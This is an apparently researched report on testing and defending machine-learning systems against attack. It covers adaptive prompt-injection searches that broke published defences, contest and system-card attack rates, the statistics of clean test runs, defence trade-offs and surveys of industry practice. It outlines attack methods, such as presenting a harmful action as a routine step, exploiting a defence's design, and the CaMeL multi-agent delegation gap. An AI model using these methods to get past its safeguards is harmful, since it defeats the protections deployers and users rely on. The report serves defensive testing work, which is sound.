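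The human attackers beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search tried only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

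A contest's success rate per attempt depends heavily on who takes part. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. PromptGuard surely didn't help the attackers. More likely, different people submitted different numbers of attempts, and some had learned from the undefended version.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

The problem is clearest with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with any of the defences or with none. A developer who added Spotlighting and ran the standard test would have seen a perfect score and might well have credited Spotlighting, though the model scored the same with no defence. The search then succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

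A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers have often read these attacks and sometimes trained on them, so a good score may show only that the model resists old attacks. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with reported near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Many of their successful attacks presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's own task, which a filter trained on obvious attacks has trouble detecting.

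The search is even more effective when it uses details of the defence. Against MELON running on Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how MELON worked. When the researchers supplied that information, the search found text that had no harmful effect when the assistant was only summarising, and success rose to 95%. No collection of attacks written before MELON existed would have included this technique, because there was no reason to invent it.

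Automated scoring can also make attacks look more successful than they are. An attack that learns from a score will exploit mistakes in the scoring, and one attacker found that repeating a phrase over and over received high scores without showing anything useful about StruQ. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand. A smaller team can do the same, since it will rarely have thousands to read.

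The researchers gave their attackers large resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much a criminal would have to spend. In the attacks on filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually wouldn't see. Still, when the search succeeded, it often did so quickly. The median number of queries to a first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence, and an attacker with few resources could manage the low end of that range.

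A more serious limit is that the published rates are for one defence at a time, although the researchers say that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks either. The study therefore doesn't show how much protection a company would get from combining a filter, a restriction on what the assistant may send, and an employee who approves each payment.

Nasr and colleagues also did not test defences in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Attacks on such systems were bound to fail in most of the study's scenarios, although these designs suit only some tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence that the earlier tests were too weak, but much weaker evidence that no defence can work.

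It also measured how the defences affected ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's normal tasks with no defence, but 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. This drop makes PIGuard's comparatively good result in the table less impressive.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of getting n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

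p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For n = 300 this gives about 1%, so the team can be fairly confident that fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed. But an attacker may be able to try many times. With k tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 63% when p = 1% and k = 100.

A stronger claim takes far more testing. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the team would need about 5,840 attempts with no successes.

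Even these calculations are optimistic, because real attempts aren't independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one attempt. If the team makes 300 attempts, ten on each of 30 tasks, it has sampled only 30 tasks. If all of them fail, ten similar attempts per task could still succeed at least once on as many as 9.5% of all tasks.

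Tasks also differ in difficulty, so the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while the success rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. Presumably attacks succeeded early on the easy tasks and kept failing on the hard ones. A team should measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly, since it can't calculate it from the rate for a single attempt.

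An attacker who learns causes the opposite and more dangerous error. For example, an attacker might spend the first 50 attempts on a task learning how the assistant reacts, with no chance of success, and then have a 10% chance of success on each later attempt. A team that stops at 50 attempts on each of six tasks will record 300 failures and calculate an upper bound of 1% on the success rate per attempt. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one task will have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

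The example is invented, but Nasr and colleagues saw something similar with Data Sentinel. The defence refused their attacker's simple attempts at first. Partway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked, then improved quickly until it settled on text that exploited the details of the defence. In the GPT-5 Mini results, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in none of 80 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 4% on its success rate. That bound was correct for the fixed attack, but it did not apply to the search that broke 75% of the same cases.

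### Prompt injection results from 2026

Public contests now provide a regular supply of new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and every model was vulnerable to some attacks. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Opus 4.5 gave way 63% of the time to a hundred strong attacks, so how resistant a model appears can depend heavily on the choice of attacks and of measure.

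Gray Swan also builds a benchmark from its contests. The version that Anthropic used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan picked because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document it published with the model, gives these success rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
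| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from any other developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers but without its special protections against prompt injection. It tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection.

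These low numbers represent real progress, but the benchmark is a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic explains that models that contestants have targeted usually do worse on it, because people tailor attacks to them, so for fairness it reports only models that were not in the contests. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it means the figures describe models that contestants had not yet had a chance to study, whereas attackers will soon have that chance with a released product.

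The figures for one model can also change within weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the benchmark as it stood then. By 1 September the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks. It had also changed how the test handled blocked requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

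That change affects how to interpret the Fable 5.1 results. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and this happened in roughly half of the coding runs. Anthropic found similar attack success rates for the two models, with one success in 1,653 runs for Opus 4.8 and four in 5,471 for Fable 5.1. But with only one success, the true rate for Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.34%, several times the observed rate for Fable 5.1.

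The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 rests on a separate test of browsing. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when the model had two extra layers of protection, one scanning incoming text and the other blocking dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Zero out of 129 is a very good result, but even if we treat the scenarios as a random sample of what attackers will try, the upper bound on the success rate is still 2.3%. The headline's "may have solved" is about the strongest claim this evidence can support.

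An agent's resistance to attack depends at least as much on what it is doing as on which model it uses. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface, clicking and typing like a person, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Most of the remaining successes against Fable 5.1 were also in graphical computer use, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. A supplier's coding figures are therefore a poor guide for a company whose assistant works through a screen.

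Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but says the model is in one respect more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. In October Anthropic released a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of these tests left out the additional safeguards that customers get.

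Automated attackers are becoming a normal part of pre-release testing. Standard tricks such as encoding a request or wrapping it in role-play now rarely work on the best-tested models, and automated jailbreaks come mostly from a second model that rewrites its prompt after each refusal. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the variations in their search, and much stronger models have appeared since. With one of these, the same search would probably do better against the original targets, but its success against current models is harder to predict because they have improved too.

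Skilled people still have a role in this testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, lists Gray Swan contests in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes in which people attack production agents, including the software around the model. That contest comes much closer to testing what a deployer wants to know, which is whether the whole product can be made to do harm.

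### What testing costs, and what a week can buy

An engineer who can connect the assistant to a public benchmark might need only a day or two to run known attacks against it. Most of that time goes into building a fake mailbox and making sure the test can't send real email.

An automated adaptive attack takes more skill, because someone has to understand the defence and write a score that measures real progress. A team can start from the open-source program that Nasr and colleagues used as the basis for their search, but the work would still take a capable person perhaps one or two weeks. Eighty cases at 800 queries each come to 64,000 runs, which would cost $3,200 in computing at an assumed five cents a run. Their search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a limit of 200 would cut that cost by three-quarters and probably miss little.

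Skilled people are the most expensive part of testing. The prizes in the 2025 competition came to $20,000, and the organisers also had to build a platform and find human judges for cases where the automatic scoring failed. A company could instead hire two or three specialists for a few weeks. It would get fewer ideas, but it could show the specialists its design in confidence.

A team with only one week should still try each method briefly. It could define success and set up the fake mailbox on Monday, then try known attacks on Tuesday with the defence on and off. On Wednesday and Thursday, it could run an automated search over ten tasks while two colleagues who know how the defence works attack it by hand. On Friday, it could read the successful attacks and rerun them, since a language model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time.

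By then the team will know whether attacks that take little effort work against the assistant. One confirmed success is enough to disprove the claim that no outsider's email can make the assistant send a message. The successful attacks will also show which permissions make the damage possible. If they all depend on the assistant sending email without approval, the team will know to look at that permission first.

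The team learns much less from a week in which no attack succeeds. Even if every attack fails on all ten tasks, the same attackers could still succeed on as many as 26% of similar tasks, and more patient attackers might do better. The team also won't have a reliable estimate of how often rare failures happen, or know what attacks several hundred strangers would think of. Because the supplier may replace the model next month, the team should save the attacks that came closest to working, which take about an hour to rerun.

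## Choosing defences and counting their costs

When a test finds a successful attack, the team can retrain the model on attacks, adopt a method with a mathematical guarantee, put a filter in front of the model, or limit what the system can reach and do if someone fools it. These defences have very different drawbacks, and a team that compares only attack success rates can easily choose the wrong one.

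### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs that carry their correct labels. For each batch of pictures, the training program searches for the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that increases it. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(θ, x + d, y) ], the search is the inner maximum and the weight adjustment is the outer minimum.

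An early version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks, shows the effect on CIFAR-10 at e = 8/255. An ordinary model classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 87.14% and 44.04%, so it lost less than eight points of ordinary accuracy and gained 44 points of robust accuracy. Using the same attacks on every model matters because published results can be unreliable. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when researchers ran this set on more than 50 defended models, the published results were often more than ten points too high.

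*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides more recent figures, comparing 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. In this table, CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Pictures and limit e | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, attacked pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
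|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%). Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared only robust models with a published score for an ordinary model of the same design, the average drop in accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include models from as early as 2018, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so a developer starting today might do somewhat better.

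Better engineering probably won't remove the loss of accuracy completely, because an ordinary model gets some of its accuracy from the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, and a robust model can't rely on them. Training also takes longer. If the search takes ten steps, each batch needs about eleven rounds of computation instead of one. More data and larger models help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites research suggesting that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient.

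Adversarial training can fail when the attacker does something the developer didn't train for. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to the attacks used in training, and a model trained against tiny colour changes may still misjudge a rotated picture. Language models have the same problem. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke included models trained to resist prompt injection.

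### Methods with a guarantee

Some methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer, whatever the attack. The most practical one for large networks is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the new range of possible noisy copies overlaps so much with the old one that the vote can't change by much.

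Suppose at least a share pA of noisy copies gets the winning answer, at most a share pB gets the runner-up, and the noise has standard deviation s. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. An attacker who moves the picture a distance r can at worst reduce the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/s) and raise the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/s). Setting these equal gives the certified radius:

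R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

No change smaller than R can alter the answer. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This is less protection than it sounds. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1). If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, a distance of 0.64 allows about three steps out of 255 in each value. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows less than half a step. The benchmark's limit of 8/255 per value allows a distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, well outside the certified radius.

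The certificate doesn't cover a sticker, a crop or a rotation that moves the picture further than R. It shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large radius. It also gives no protection if someone has poisoned the training data, or if the attacker swaps the whole picture for another, as the tax fraudsters in China did with their video. For text, even defining a small change is hard. The NIST taxonomy describes an attack that draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters, which keeps the meaning but completely changes the text.

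Smoothing takes a lot of computing because the system has to estimate pA by running the model many times on every input. Suppose the required confidence is 99.9% and the model gives the same answer for every noisy copy. With s = 0.5, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 1.2 and 100,000 copies certify about 1.9, so a hundred times the computing increases the radius by roughly half. More noise can also increase the radius, but it blurs the picture, so the model makes more mistakes. NIST notes that in practice smoothing certifies only some of the inputs.

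Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic to prove that no input change within the limit can alter the answer. The first tools worked on small networks. Later ones handle larger networks, but they are still slow and support only some kinds of arithmetic. A team might reasonably use formal verification for a small model that reads a few sensors, but it is not currently an option for the large language model in an email assistant.

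### Filters and rare attacks

Filters, which screen inputs or outputs for signs of an attack, are popular because a team can add one without changing the main model. But attacks are usually rare, which is a problem for filters.

Suppose a company receives a million emails a month and ten of them contain attacks. Its filter detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless emails. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in a thousand is real. If a is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

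aD / (aD + (1 − a)F).

At five minutes per alarm, the company's staff would spend more than 800 hours a month checking them. If the filter blocked emails automatically instead, it would block 10,000 harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 while the detection rate stayed the same.

The same filter is much more useful where attacks are common. If 1% of the prompts sent to a public chatbot are attempted jailbreaks, half of the filter's alarms will be real. A team should therefore estimate how often attacks occur before it buys a filter, because it can't work this out from a vendor's detection rate.

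Repeated alarms are better evidence of an attack than a single alarm. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports that its researchers seldom succeeded at the first attempt when they attacked deployed systems, even with full knowledge of how the systems worked. It suggests that a system should stop answering someone who has sent several bad inputs. If alarms were independent, a harmless user who sets off the filter 1% of the time would do so three times in a row about once in a million. They aren't fully independent, since a security researcher will set off the filter repeatedly, but a lockout still disturbs far fewer people than blocking every suspicious message. Lockouts work less well for email, where an attacker can keep changing addresses.

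The 99% figure is also doubtful, because it is normally measured on a fixed set of known attacks. NIST cites a result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly, so a filter doesn't avoid the original problem. Filters can also make a system less useful when nobody is attacking it. Two of those that Nasr and colleagues tested cut the ordinary work an assistant completed nearly in half.

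### Limits on what a fooled system can do

A team can also assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and limit the damage. The basic rule is least privilege. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this as giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task and withdrawing them afterwards. An email assistant that can draft replies but not send them can't leak a contract on its own, however persuasive the attacker's message is. The drawback is that an employee has to check and send every draft, and someone who approves two hundred a day will probably stop reading them.

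Some products are useless without the risky permission, so researchers have looked for ways to keep it while separating trusted from untrusted input. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Julie a summary of the job applicants. A planning model receives only this request and a list of tools, and writes a short program that fetches the records, has a second model summarise them and sends the summary to Julie. The second model reads the records but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every piece of data came from and can check that origin against security rules before each action.

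An attacker who has hidden instructions in an applicant's record can spoil the summary but can't add a second recipient, because the planning model finished writing the program before anything read the record. This protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

However, it depends on the boundary holding. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a gap in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Each agent treats a message from the agent above it as its user's request. In their test, a coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model processed the attacker's text as part of a trusted request, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider, even though every agent was running CaMeL correctly. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate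 channels, and the software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL and multi-CaMeL affected agents' success on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Averaged over five models, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when the data showed that one was necessary. Developers also had to specify the format of each tool's output in advance.

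On a separate benchmark with 949 attacked cases per model, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no defence to 0.2% with CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the security argument based on the design is better evidence than the 0.0% result. That argument also has limits, because the researchers switched off the rules about where data may go and so didn't test attacks that only corrupt a message's content. They also report that the current software can lose track of some indirect connections between untrusted data and later values.

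A stricter separation can make an agent useless. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that fixes software bugs reported by strangers. When the agent with permission to change the code received nothing from the bug report, it had no information about what to fix, and its success rate fell from 61.2% to zero. The paper's design lets a reading agent, which has no permissions, pass on hints of at most 100 characters (200 in the office tasks of AgentDojo) after a detector has checked each one.

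| Task and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success rate, fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Total separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

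The CaMeL row is a slightly unfair comparison because Hu and colleagues allowed its planning model three attempts instead of the usual ten to save computing. The original CaMeL paper reported about 35%. Twin Agent roughly doubled the cost of each bug fix, and its result on AgentDojo's Slack messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a large drop that its average does not show.

Hu and colleagues then attacked Twin Agent using knowledge of its design. They took over the reading agent every time. In 57 of 232 cases, at least one malicious hint got past the detector, and in 11 of those (4.7% of the total) the other agent carried out the attack. None of the 11 succeeded again when rerun five times, so luck played a part, but an attacker can keep trying by filing more bug reports.

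Twin Agent relies on strong models being hard to fool with a short message, and that could stop being true. Twin Agent seems a sensible choice where someone reviews the code before release. For an agent that makes payments, CaMeL is probably worth using even though it completes fewer tasks.

### When the surrounding system can carry the risk

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies shouldn't build robust models. They start with a break-even calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by using a robust model. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model is no less accurate on attacks than on other inputs, and all errors cost the same. The two models are then equally accurate overall when z = pA. If the ordinary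 model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. That is a loss of at most 0.95 points, far less than the average losses Bunzel found.

They recommend cheaper measures that hinder attacks or make them easier to notice. A company can require a credit card before anyone may query the model, retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working, or have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. Digital signatures on training examples and their labels reveal later tampering. To protect personal records in the training data, the company can use differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record affects the output much. Google and the US Census Bureau already use it. In the Chinese tax fraud, registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better defence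 than any improvement to the face recognition model.

This argument is convincing for many products, but it depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of a million inputs with ten attacks, a model that loses 7.9 points of accuracy makes about 79,000 more ordinary mistakes. If it resists three-quarters of attacks, as the best CIFAR-10 model does, it stops seven or eight of them. The exchange is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That ratio is absurd for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it may be realistic for a malware filter, since a wrongly blocked file might waste $20 of an employee's time and a ransomware infection can cost a company millions. The accuracy figures come from image models, so a security company would have to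 measure its own.

The argument also fails when the attacker has a copy of the model. Researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found the list it used to avoid flagging legitimate software, and added text from that list to malicious files, which the product then accepted. Cylance had no surrounding system to rely on, because anyone could buy the product and experiment on it. Raff and colleagues agree that robust methods were one of the few workable remedies in this case. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close easier routes of attack.

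They put the probability of poisoning near zero for an ordinary company, which looks too low given that many large training sets draw on web domains that are for sale. The system around a model can also have flaws. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports frequent vulnerabilities in the code that combined several models' outputs, and a more accurate model would not have fixed them.

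For the email assistant, Raff and colleagues' advice still applies well. The team can't retrain a model it rents, and nobody can certify a model that large, so it should start with permissions and separation, then add a filter if the false alarms are tolerable. The malware filter's only job is to judge each file. Backups limit the damage, but the team will probably also have to accept the trade-offs of making the model somewhat more robust.

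### Too few defences, or too few usable ones?

A team looking for a defence will find many papers but few products. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards research on attacks too much. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The imbalance was greater at security conferences and journals (2.1 to 1) than at AI ones (1.12 to 1).

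Zhang's explanation is that an attack paper needs to break only one version of one model, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks on many models without interfering with ordinary use. New chatbots also give attackers something to publish every few months, while researchers who publish a defence are embarrassed if someone later breaks it.

The paper count is weaker evidence than the explanation. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. One review of attacks on models with hidden internals accounts for 172 of those attack papers and only five of the defence papers. Without that review, the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1. Leaving out a review of certified robustness instead raises it to 1.9 to 1. Most of the reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers, but the ratio depends too much on which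 reviews are included to show how many defence papers the field needs.

In the same May 2026 paper, Zhang sets out the opposing view that the field already has enough defences but lacks ways to turn them into products. These defences slow systems down, reduce accuracy or require new hardware, and the engineering work to solve those problems rarely leads to a publication. Some companies may also have good defences that they keep secret.

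Research on backdoors supports this view. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, reviewed eight defences and found that most required major changes to how a company trains its models. One needed an ensemble of 1,000 models, and another made training three to twelve times slower. They doubted that engineers outside large companies would use any of them. Their alternative, which an ordinary team could adopt, was to adjust settings that developers already tune, such as those controlling how the model learns. The protection was modest: an attacker had to poison three to five times as much of the training data, and the model lost only a little accuracy.

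Zhang accepts that translation may be the main obstacle in some areas, but replies that defences known only inside companies do not add to the field's shared knowledge of what works. For example, a company that had turned CaMeL's 2025 design straight into a product with several agents would have shipped the gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found a year later. They could find the gap, and other companies can now fix it, because the design was public.

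## How companies weigh speed against security

A published defence helps only if the people building a product know about it, have time to install it and will accept its drawbacks. Since 2020 researchers have been asking practitioners whether these conditions hold. Many had never weighed speed against security because they didn't know that anyone could attack a model.

### The first studies

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to a developer who built models and to the person in charge of security, who was sometimes the same person. All 28 considered AI security important to their business, but only three said they secured their machine-learning systems. Another 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. Only five of the 28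 had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". That was a reasonable priority in 2020. More worryingly, many security analysts assumed that popular software for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, was already secure against adversarial attacks. It wasn't, so each side could believe that someone else had dealt with the problem.

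The sample had no start-ups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. These organisations should have been better prepared than most, so the average organisation was probably doing worse.

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) report on an online survey they ran from July to October 2020. They kept 83 complete responses, mostly from people working in Europe. Although 65% called securing their models important or very important, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks the questionnaire described, which included evasion and poisoning. People who rated security as important knew no more about it than the others. In companies of every size, some respondents said that nobody was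 responsible for securing the models. The researchers did not pay respondents and announced the topic in advance, so they probably attracted people with more interest in security than average.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They also approached two large multinationals, which declined after internal risk assessments. Each participant drew a system they had worked on and marked where someone could attack it. Participants often moved from attacks on models to ordinary security. One, for example, began with evasion and went on to discuss who had the company's access keys. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four thought the threat was somebody else's responsibility.

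Three participants reported that people at their companies checked the system's work for reasons unrelated to security. These checks also make some attacks harder, but the companies did not think of them as protections, so a survey question about "defences against adversarial attacks" could miss them.

### Why teams left models undefended

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, investigated why companies weren't using known defences. They recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement didn't mention security, and the interviewers let participants describe their projects before raising the subject. The 21 participants, mostly data scientists and engineers, were spread over five continents and had between one and 14 years of experience. They had built or supplied data for predictive models,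 for purposes such as sales forecasting, speech recognition and military intelligence.

Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence, and only one had tested a model against attacks before release. The rest measured accuracy, tested the surrounding computers for ordinary weaknesses, or did no security testing. One data scientist came fairly close to red-teaming by inviting colleagues to give the model any input they liked and promising a treat to whoever broke it. This is a good way to find obvious failures, but a few colleagues typing in odd values are unlikely to find what an automated search would.

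None of the 21 monitored a model for attacks after release. Some tracked accuracy, and one engineer's team sometimes compared current data with data from a month earlier, which might reveal a large poisoning attack. Others waited for clients to complain. These methods would be unlikely to catch a fraudster who used evasion to get a single payment approved.

The lack of monitoring also affects how much companies spend on security. Grosse and colleagues found that defences were more common where people had encountered or expected a circumvention. Managers who never hear of an attack will see little reason to pay for defences, or for monitoring that might reveal attacks.

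Participants who had heard of the attacks sometimes misunderstood them. One engineer worked for a data-science contractor that offered its models through an exposed API, which let outsiders send inputs and receive answers. The engineer agreed that evasion was a concern, but thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems and modify the data there. In fact, an outsider could have attacked through the API by repeatedly changing an input and checking the answer. Even a short threat model listing who could send inputs would probably have exposed the mistake.

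A manager in banking made a similar error by expecting the security team to stop any attack before it reached the bank's models. Clients were already allowed past the team's defences to send data to the models and get back predictions such as credit scores. A dishonest client could send ordinary-looking queries to find out about the private records in the training data.

Participants rarely knew whose job it was to prevent attacks on models. Only one reported a dedicated team. Others assigned the job to the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Several data scientists didn't know how their company collected its data, and one data engineer knew little about what colleagues would build with it. This is a particular problem for poisoning, because the attacker tampers with data while one team is handling it and the damage appears later in another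 team's model.

The main exception was a data scientist at a defence contractor, who said his team saw such attacks all the time. The team had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to tell data suppliers that the threat was real.

Several participants liked the idea of defences but expected other priorities to come first. A logistics engineer said projects had very short schedules, with "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The defence contractor's data scientist estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. An analyst said a bank would refuse to give up any accuracy because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt, not the people building the models. The logistics engineer, however, thought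 customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse.

The objection about accuracy may well be right. According to Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation, a company that faces few attacks can easily make more mistakes with a robust model than with an ordinary one. To apply this, the bank would need to know roughly how often people attack it and what a successful attack costs, but nobody in the study was monitoring for attacks. Companies see the loss of accuracy in every report but don't see the benefit of the defence, so they will tend to reject the defence even when it is worth having.

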